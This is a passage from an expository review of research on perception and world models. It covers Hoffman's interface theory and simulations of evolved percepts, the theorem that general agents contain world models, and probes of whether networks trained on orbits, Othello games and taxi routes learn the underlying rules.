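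Now give the creature a second need, for which the payoffs are 0, 0, 10 and 10. The ranking reverses. The creature that keeps the order can simply choose green, and it earns 7.5. The creature that sees 0 and 3 as red earns only 5, because each of its colours now covers one worthless amount and one good one. Suppose that both needs arise equally often and that the creature always knows which one it has:

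| Percepts | First need | Second need | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 against 2 and 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0 and 3 against 1 and 2 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| All four amounts distinct | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The creature averages at most 6.25 with two percepts, however the amounts are divided between them, and at most about 7.2 with three. It does best by telling all four amounts apart, because no two of them have the same payoffs for both needs. For example, an amount of 1 is good only for the first need, and an amount of 3 only for the second.

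Having more needs makes more distinctions useful, but only distinctions that affect some payoff. If an amount of 4 were also possible and had no payoff for either need, the creature would gain nothing by distinguishing it from 0.

### Two thousand goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested this idea in evolutionary simulations. They point out that a person looking at a branch might want kindling, a weapon or a walking stick. Earlier simulations by Hoffman and others gave creatures only one payoff function.

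The argument also requires that percepts stay the same when goals change. If our small creature could switch from one set of colours to the other whenever its need changed, it would earn 7.5 on both needs with only two colours. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Psychologists still dispute how far goals can affect perception, so Berke and colleagues present the stability of percepts as a condition of their conclusion.

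The simulated world had 11 amounts of a resource, and each creature saw every amount as either red or green. A creature's percepts counted as veridical if its red amounts were all larger or all smaller than its green ones. Only about 1% of the possible colourings meet this test. Each simulation began with 1,000 creatures whose colourings were random. In each generation, every creature made 100 choices among 2 to 11 amounts. For each choice, the program drew a payoff function from a fixed set. The creature knew which function applied, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and took an amount of that colour. Creatures that earned more had more offspring, which inherited the parent's colouring, but each of the 11 colours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping.

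Berke and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of nine numbers of payoff functions, with 1,500 generations per run. They excluded functions that only rise or only fall, because these automatically favour veridical percepts. With a single payoff function, the most common colouring at the end was veridical in 8% of runs, and most of these were lopsided cases in which the best amounts happened to be near one end. The most common colouring was veridical in 12% of runs with 5 functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all surviving creatures divided the amounts as evenly as possible, five in one colour and six in the other.

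They also ran simulations with only two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. When the functions were nearly identical, only 10% of runs ended with veridical percepts. The figure was 91% when the overlap was about a half, and 100% when it was about a tenth. So a creature may not need thousands of goals to develop veridical percepts if it has two that are different enough.

A creature that can only tell "low" from "high" knows little about the world, so being "veridical" is a modest achievement here. The result also depends on neighbouring amounts having similar payoffs. Merging 5 with 6 then loses little payoff under most functions, while merging 1 with 11 loses a lot under many. If payoffs varied at random from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no colouring to have an advantage. They reply that an animal would then have no reason to perceive the amount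 at all, which seems right. The assumption of similar payoffs is also where they differ most from Prakash and colleagues, whose theorem allows any fitness function.

### A beetle with a nose and eyes

Martínez found that even a single sense can do better with veridical percepts if another sense supplies the rest of the information. His example is a bark beetle that chooses a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, the smell varies from 0 to 1, and the nose sends one of four signals to the part of the beetle that decides. The eyes report the colour separately. The best smell is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light trees.

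The nose can't signal how good a tree is without a guess about the colour of its bark. The best signals based on such a guess earn the beetle an average of 0.44, on a scale where the best possible tree is worth 1. If the signals instead keep the order of the smells, the beetle can choose the lowest signal among dark trees and the highest among light ones, and it earns 0.66. Martínez then moved the best smells for dark and light trees closer together. The signals that kept the order lost their advantage only when the two payoff curves mostly overlapped.

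With a single payoff curve that peaks in the middle, Martínez got the same result as Hoffman. Signals that tracked payoffs earned 0.67, while the best signals that preserved the order of the quantities earned 0.48. He concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for very simple creatures, in which each signal leads directly to one action. Angelucci's *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* reports a similar reversal of Hoffman's result in a model with a changing environment, where organisms with partly accurate vision do better.

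Hoffman had already answered an early version of the point about many tasks. In the Psychonomic Society's *True enough*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan defended the view that perception is accurate enough to support true inferences about the world, and added that organisms have many tasks and need flexible representations. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash agreed that each organism has many fitness functions. They suggested that evolution groups similar functions together, as a compromise between a separate representation for each function and a single one for all of them. On this view, the objects that people see are an economical way of handling many payoffs at once, and our representations are widely useful because they suit many fitness functions, without needing to be true as well.

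This is correct about the cause, since selection acts only on payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept it and say that their winning creatures still have interfaces. But in their simulations, the interface that suited many payoffs also kept the order of the amounts, so a creature could have both an interface and the correct order. Singh and Prakash are right that this need not happen, and their simulations suggest that a complicated fitness function can mix several features of the world so that no percept reveals any of them separately. However, those simulations used one complicated function rather than many different ones.

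### Perceiving and choosing

In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, the psychologist John Hummel objected that Hoffman's games confuse perception with behaviour. In one game, the amounts run from 0 to 100, and the best amount is 50. The "veridical" creature sees these amounts as four colours, with a boundary between two of them at 50, so it can't see the differences that matter most. Hummel thought it would do much better if the colour boundaries were shifted by half a band.

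He also asked what would happen if the best amount were 50 on Wednesday and 75 on Thursday. The veridical creature can see that 75 is more than 50, so it only has to learn a new preference. The interface creature sees 75 and 25 as the same, because on Wednesday they were equally bad.

Singh and Prakash replied that moving the colours would make the creature's estimates of the amount less precise, so Hummel's repair makes its percepts fitter by making them less veridical. They added that only interface percepts survived in other simulations where both perception and action evolved, and that they saw no reason in principle why interface creatures couldn't adapt to new payoffs just as quickly. The first reply is fair if being veridical means estimating the amount as precisely as possible. The other two are weaker. The foraging simulations used a single payoff function, so they didn't test what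 happens when payoffs change. And an interface creature that sees 25 and 75 as the same can't adapt by changing its preferences, so it has to change what it perceives, which may take generations.

Another psychologist, Barton Anderson, raised a related objection about salt. Both too little and too much are bad for an animal, so percepts that track payoffs would make the two feel the same. The animal would know that something was wrong but not whether to eat more salt or less. Similarly, a thermostat with only two states, "fine" and "not fine", couldn't determine whether to turn the heat on or off.

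### Accurate about what?

Hoffman's strongest definitions of veridical perception require percepts to be among the things in the world. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that no serious theory of representation requires this. The sentence "snow is white" is a true representation of snow, although the sentence isn't white or cold. Cohen argued that we have to know what a percept represents before we can decide whether it is accurate.

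On this view, the creature in the small game above that sees 1 and 2 as green has a percept that means "good amount", and it is always right. The game then compares creatures that perceive quantity accurately with creatures that perceive payoff accurately, and it isn't surprising that the second kind earn more. The beetle's percept of the bottle is likewise wrong if it means "female" but right if it means "shiny brown surface", in which case only his response is a mistake. Cohen's complaint about the definition has less force against the games themselves, because there a creature counts as veridical if its percepts merely keep the order of the amounts.

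Hoffman denies that percepts are accurate even about payoffs. According to Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he answered that they are "satisficing solutions", good enough to beat the competition, and not veridical representations of fitness. This is plausible for real animals, which only have to be slightly fitter than their rivals. But a percept that is roughly right about fitness still represents it, just as an imprecise thermometer represents temperature. Cohen could accept Hoffman's point that the accuracy may be poor.

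Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, took a position between the two. He agreed that percepts need not resemble objects, but argued that they can be truthful about relations and that evolution should favour this. Perceiving that one amount is greater than another would be an example. Korzybski made much the same claim about maps.

### Evolution as an icon

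Interface theory begins with evolutionary biology, which describes animals, predators, food and genes. If physical objects are only icons, so are all of these. Scientific American's *Did Humans Evolve to See Things as They Really Are?* raises this problem with the example of mimicry, since a harmless animal gains from resembling a dangerous one only if the dangerous one exists. Hummel argues that if the theory were true, nobody could ever know it, because the rulers and timers scientists would use to test it would also be icons.

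Singh and Prakash answer that no scientific theory can be proved, and that theirs is falsifiable. For example, it predicts that an electron has no definite spin when nobody observes it, and they cite an experiment on electrons 1.3 kilometres apart whose result is consistent with this. But quantum theory had predicted that result without relying on evolution, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that natural selection hid reality from us.

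The more important defence is universal Darwinism, the idea that variation, selection and inheritance will produce adaptation in anything, whatever it is made of. Prakash and colleagues assume this in their theorem, which needs competing strategies and payoffs but not real animals or DNA. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's argument defeats itself and that the appeal to universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma. The defence does seem to leave a gap. Mathematics can show what would happen if reality contained populations that compete for payoffs, but the evidence that it does contain them comes from observing fossils, finches and bacteria.

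A more limited version of the theory avoids this problem. In this version, some perceptions systematically misrepresent some things, as the beetle's do, and we can use the rest of our knowledge to find out which ones. Most of Hoffman's critics could accept that.

The simulations don't have the problem either, because the people who write them know exactly what the creatures' world contains and can compare it with the creatures' percepts. The creatures are also artificial agents that acquire their percepts through selection for reward, and this is as close as Berke and colleagues come to the training of AI systems. In their results, selection for a single task usually left creatures that merged very different amounts if these paid the same. Selection for many dissimilar tasks left creatures whose percepts kept the order of the amounts. (The theorem of Richens and colleagues, on what agents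 with many goals must have learned, concerns a related question.)

Berke and colleagues expect that the percepts of creatures that perceive several features at once will come to match the world, as long as the tasks far outnumber the features. If a creature has more perceptual dimensions than tasks, it can use a separate dimension for each task's payoffs, and its percepts may never come to match the world.

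## Agents with many goals: what they must know about their environment

The simulations of Berke and colleagues only show how having many tasks affects one kind of creature. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that any agent that does well enough at enough goals, however it works inside, must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They also proved that anyone who can query the agent can recover what it has learned. This counts against Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no stored description of the world.

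### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking an action in one state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state the environment is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a good approximation of all these probabilities. For a robot pushing a stiff door, the model would include an estimate of the probability that the door opens.

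The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, and its depth is then that of the longest one. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

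An agent has a failure rate of d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with d = 0.5 achieves it at least 40% of the time.

The theorem covers agents that don't choose at random. If such an agent has failure rate d for goals up to depth n, its choices determine each probability P to within

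√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and d = 0, the error is at most 0.1. With d = 0.5, the error limit is the same when n = 101. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one must also be this accurate if it maintains that success rate for goals of depth 5,001.

### How choices reveal the model

Suppose someone wants to find the probability P that the door opens when the robot pushes it. They pick a number k and give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can raise its left arm and then push the closed door 25 times, with the door opening at most k times, or it can raise its right arm and make the same 25 pushes, with the door opening more than k times. Raising an arm doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one alternative. Each push adds two sub-goals (get to the closed door and push it, then obtain the required result) and raising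 the arm adds one, so the goal has depth 51.

If k is 0, "more than k" is almost certain to succeed, and if k is 25, "at most k" is certain to. Somewhere in between, a good robot switches from its right arm ("more than k") to its left ("at most k"). Suppose P is 0.3. The door then opens at most 6 times with probability 34%, and at most 7 times with probability 51%, so the best possible robot raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28 for P. The robot never has to push the door, because the questioner only needs to see which arm it raises first.

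A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse of two alternatives only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With P = 0.3, the robot could first raise its left arm at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.24, 0.28 or 0.32. Repeating the questions for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

For a rare event with P = 0.01, n = 51 and d = 0, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. A door with a 1% chance of opening on each push stays shut through all 25 pushes 78% of the time, so the best robot bets on "at most 0", as it would if the door were permanently locked. It makes the same choices for every P below about 2.7%. Its choices distinguish a 1% chance from none only with at least 69 pushes, which means a depth of 139. An agent with shorter goals can leave such events out of its model and lose very little.

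A goal about 25 pushes, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures, about 33.5 million. Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only two alternatives are enough to estimate P, the chance that a push opens the door. For example, the robot might choose between opening the door with one push and failing to open it several times in a row. If P is 0.3, the best robot chooses three failures over one success, because 0.7³ = 0.343, but it chooses one success over four failures, because 0.7⁴ = 0.240. These two choices show that P is between about 0.275 and 0.318.

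### Agents that look one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula gives no bound, and Richens and colleagues proved that no better method exists for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose that pushing and kicking are equally likely to open a door. A robot that wants the door open at the next step can always push, and this is the best it can do whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from its choices. Similarly, a thermostat's rule works as long as heating warms the room more than not heating does, however quickly that happens.

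Richens and colleagues also tried their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They let agents learn from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then queried them with a simplified procedure that compares runs of successes with runs of failures. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 50 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own errors about the environment.

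Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method worked anyway because they did well on average. But these agents were designed to build an explicit model from their experience and plan with it, so the experiment tests whether the questions can recover a model that is already there. It gives no evidence that an agent designed without a model would acquire one, and only the proof supports that claim.

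### MuZero and value equivalence

Some of the best game-playing programs seem to contradict the theorem, because their models leave out most of the world. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It turns the current position into a list of numbers. For each move it considers, it computes a new list and predicts the immediate reward. From each list it also predicts the position's value (how well the game is likely to go from there) and which moves are worth trying. It plans by repeating these steps many times, without ever working out what the board would look like after each move.

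Training adjusted MuZero only to make its predictions of rewards, values and moves more accurate. The lists did not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, at all three board games, although AlphaZero's designers had given it the rules.

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of assigning value, if they always predict the same values. They can still predict different outcomes. Suppose that a door leads to room A half the time and to room B the other half, and that A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and a third room, C, is worth 5. The door's true value is then 5. A model on which the door always leads to C is wrong every time about the room, but it also gives the door a value of 5, so using it doesn't make an agent's choices any worse.

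If the agent is given another goal, for which C is worth 10 and the other rooms are worth nothing, the door's true value is 0 but the model predicts 10. With three rooms there are only two independent probabilities, and in this case the two goals together rule out every model except the true one. Christopher Grimm and colleagues, who introduced the term "value equivalence" in 2020, proved more generally that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment, until only a correct one is left.

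MuZero doesn't conflict with the theorem. It learned each game for one kind of reward, so a model that was right about that reward was enough, while the theorem's agents must handle any goal from a very large class. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much less a single reward requires. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies, or ways to assign an action to each state. If we start with no information about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be best, so learning which one is best gives us 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits. That is about as much as six characters of text, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The 46-bit figure is the same for any reward that isn't equal in all states.

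### Agents that are good at only some goals

Harwood and colleagues also find the theorem's goals unnatural, because succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual probabilities. Asking a robot to bet on how often a door will open in 25 pushes is indeed not very different from asking it for the probability. This makes the theorem less surprising but doesn't make it wrong. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also force an agent to learn a model, but they haven't proved this for everyday tasks such as making tea.

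The theorem gives an accurate model even for a poor agent, provided that its failure rate doesn't grow with the length of the goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this condition never holds for a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the goal and the current state alone. Its failure rate exceeds any given level below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. For example, if an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve a sub-goal, it is less than 1% as likely to achieve a goal that repeats the sub-goal 500 times.

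They propose testing an agent on one transition at a time, and they prove a tighter bound for the transitions that pass. In one example with n = 100, the new bound limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original. They then tried the test in a 625-state maze. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the test, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at places where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test needs each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is only useful where somebody has already measured the environment. But an agent with an accurate model of some places and a bad model of others is probably closer to real systems than the agent in the original theorem.

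### Worlds that agents see only in part

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see the complete state of its environment. To address this, Cifuentes first extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. These agents' failure rate must be below 0.5, because a robot that knows nothing and raises an arm at random succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot. The guarantee is also weaker, and the error can be as large as 0.18 for P = 0.5, n = 51 and d = 0.

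Cifuentes then proved that the same guarantee holds even if all states look alike to the agent. If the robot is blindfolded and wanders at random, it will eventually push the door 25 times, because there is no time limit. Its success then depends only on which arm it raised at the start. To choose well for every k, it must know roughly how likely the door is to open, although it will never find out whether it succeeded. This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it need not know the underlying world. The blindfolded robot always observes the same thing, so it could be a perfect agent in this sense without representing the door.

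*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines goals by observations. Each goal is a bet on whether a series of actions will produce a particular observation. To bet well on average, an agent must keep a record that distinguishes any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, even if its current observation is the same after both. In McCarthy's heating system, for example, suppose a signal to close the valve normally cools the upstairs 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time if an earlier signal had no effect. A controller with no record of earlier signals has to bet the same way in both situations. If the two are equally common, it wins half its bets, while a controller with a record wins 90%.

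Good bets don't reveal an agent's exact probabilities, because the agent bets the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by letting the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds. Ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, are enough to determine a perfect agent's probabilities to within 5 percentage points. But these are probabilities of observations, and different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. An agent that bets only on observations doesn't need to know which mechanism produced them.

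A model can also be accurate about everything an agent does and still be a poor model of the environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example that amounts to a hidden coin. At each step the agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, then gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. If the reading is right 80% of the time, each "heads" multiplies the odds of heads by 4 and each "tails" divides them by 4. An agent could leave the coin alone and take readings forever, so a complete model has to allow for infinitely many odds. An agent that always tosses again after at most three readings only encounters seven, from 1/64 to 64. A model with only those seven would predict everything that happens to this agent, but not what would happen if it took a fourth reading. Such a model would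 not be enough for the agents of Richens and colleagues, because somebody may give them a goal that requires them to act differently than they usually do.

### Who divides the world into states

The theorem takes a list of states as given. The goals and the questions used to recover the agent's model both refer to these states, so the recovered model is in the questioner's terms, even if the agent's own ontology is completely different. The theorem shows that competent agents learn how the states behave, but it gives no reason to think those states are the right way to divide up the world.

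The theorem's assumptions exclude some ways of dividing the environment into states. Suppose a door opens 90% of the time in dry weather and 10% of the time in wet weather. If the list of states leaves out the weather, the door has no fixed probability of opening, and the theorem doesn't apply. A division therefore has to include whatever affects the things in it. But it can omit everything else, and it can include distinctions that nobody would want. The list could easily include Fodor's fridgeons, the particles that exist while his fridge is switched on. An agent that was good at goals about fridgeons would then have to know how they behave.

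Even a complete set of probabilities leaves out some facts about the states. Nayebi shows that it doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Suppose pushing and pulling each open the door half the time. The door may sometimes be locked, so that neither would work, or exactly one of the two may work at any given moment. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the robot can't push and pull at once, so no goal of this kind depends on the difference. The difference isn't ineffable, though, because it can be described in words.

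Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they draw no deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. That caution is sensible for a general theorem. In the case of the door, though, a robot that chooses correctly for every k, and would choose differently if the door were stiffer, seems to know roughly how often the door opens, even if it can't state the number.

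## A network trained on planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies only to agents with goals longer than one step. A network trained to predict the next token looks only one step ahead, so the theorem gives no reason to think it will learn how the world behind the tokens works. The network might learn this anyway, and researchers have looked for signs of it in small worlds whose rules they know.

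Astronomy shows why accurate prediction doesn't settle the matter. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both men could predict where Mars would be next year. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law would give the new path of Mars, while the old ellipse would be useless.

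### From positions to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a list of positions at regular intervals. They rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values and used these values as tokens. A network of the type used for language models, with 109 million weights, learned to predict each position from the earlier ones.

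The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. Compared with a rule that predicts the planet will stay where it is, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then continued the network's training on a new task, which was to output the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. The forces that the network gave for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for a short formula that fitted the network's answers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas:

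| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. Since cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, the formula from sample 2 implies that the pull on one planet is always less than twice the pull on another. By Newton's law, a star pulls a planet nearly 20,000 times as hard at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from the sun as at 42 times that distance, and the simulated orbits covered this whole range.

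The data were sufficient to reveal the law. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's formula in all five samples. The five strange formulas all came from samples of one tuned network, which is a single function from orbits to forces, so they don't mean that the network contains five laws. The search presumably found a different formula each time because the network's outputs followed no simple rule. The sines and cosines appear because they were among the few operations the search could use.

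The force also depends on the planet's mass, which an orbit barely reveals. A light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from the same star follow almost the same path, although the force on the heavy one is much greater. A network can therefore predict their positions without distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true force values from each solar system in the test, which left distance as the only variable along the orbit. They also trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses. The search then gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

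Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but didn't mention that the outcomes were forces. Anyone who guesses this needs only one labelled point to calculate the rest, because gravitational force is inversely proportional to the squared distance. In the paper's example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

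Most of the models' answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the orbit network's but still wrong. These models were surely trained on textbooks that give Newton's law, so a model that can state a law may still not use it on unlabelled numbers. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since these 2025 ones, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

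### What a model does with a few new examples

The force experiment is one case of a more general test of a model's inductive bias, which is the way it extends a few examples to new cases. Suppose a forager learns that three mushrooms, all red and all from under oak trees, were poisonous. She might then avoid red mushrooms everywhere, treating colour as what matters, or avoid oak woods because she thinks the place matters. Her choice shows which distinctions she takes to be real, even if she can't state them.

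Vafa and colleagues measure this with the inductive-bias probe. In their simplest case, a counter starts on square 1 of a row of five squares, and the tokens are the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2, so a network that tracks the counter's position should treat them alike. To test this, they give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled sequences. They then check whether it gives the same label to new sequences that end on the same square. They repeat the procedure with 100 sets of labels, using a fresh copy of the network each time.

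On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the network scored 0.48 for treating the same square consistently and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, even though its top choice in ordinary prediction had always been a legal move.

In the orbit version, the labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine how a planet will move. The tuned copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

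### The board inside an Othello network

These results were surprising because earlier work had found a detailed representation of the world inside a similar network. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The data listed only the squares where players placed discs, with no mention of a board or colours.

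The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because another network's error rate was only 0.02% even though its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained a small second network to work out the board from the activations of the first. It was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% when it used the activations of an untrained network. They also edited the first network's activations so that one disc appeared to have changed colour. The first network's predicted moves then fitted the edited board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the errors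 fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

A simpler way of reading the board, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, at first got only about 75% of the squares right. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, raised this to 99.6% by looking for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network held the same facts about the board but classified discs this way rather than as black or white. Remembering where discs were placed, without tracking their changes of colour, is enough to get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) allowed for this and found that the simple reading still covered 92% of the distance between that score and a perfect one.

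Vafa and colleagues found much less evidence of a board representation when they applied the inductive-bias probe to their own Othello network. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart, while a network with the same architecture but no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Because the correct prediction is the same for such boards, a network trained only to predict the next move can merge them without predicting that move less accurately.

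But training on games had taught the network something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues tuned it to determine which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the network that had never seen a game. So a network that scores poorly on the probe may still represent the board, but it doesn't reliably use that representation to generalise from a few arbitrary labels.

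### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A program's legal next moves can be very weak evidence that it represents the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

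For their main experiment, they represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions, such as "north, north-east, east", between the start and end points of real taxi rides. One network learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks through the streets. For new trips, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

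Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations should be valid after both routes, but the network often accepted a continuation after one and rejected it after the other.

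To imitate detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance at each turn would affect roughly a third of routes that long. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, about 30 percentage points, so a single unexpected turn was probably enough to ruin most of the affected routes. The random-walk network was much less sensitive to detours. Even with three quarters of its turns replaced at random, 74% of its routes were valid.

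Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's current position from the activations at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to replace the representation of the taxi's true position with that of another intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit.

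On this account, the network sometimes loses track of its position on the map. It has to store thousands of intersections in a limited space, so their representations overlap. Long rides that are still far from their destination were rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the current position weakens, and the network may act as if it were somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised its success rate on a test with adversarial detours from 63% to 72%.

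This is good evidence that the network's map was better than its directions suggested, though it doesn't fully explain the failures, since more than a quarter of the rides still failed. For the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the original verdict seems right, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of the intersections. They also found that the random-walk network has similar representations for intersections with the same legal moves. Confusing two of these intersections does less harm, because a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other. A network can therefore represent states with the same next moves similarly and still tell them apart.

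Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, suggest why prediction alone may not produce a tidy map. Transformers can look back at every earlier token, so they don't have to condense the past into a compact record of the current situation. Teoh and colleagues also trained the network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues tried this on taxi routes, the share of streets they could recover from the network rose from 82% to 95%, but its success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

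### Whether the orbit network's training was at fault

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed to learn the law of gravity because of how it received its data. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values was a separate token, and training began with no indication that value 3,000 is next to value 3,001. They found that the original network's token representations only roughly preserved the order of the values, and they reason that a network can't work out gravity if it can't work out distances. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without precise information about them at some stage of its computation.

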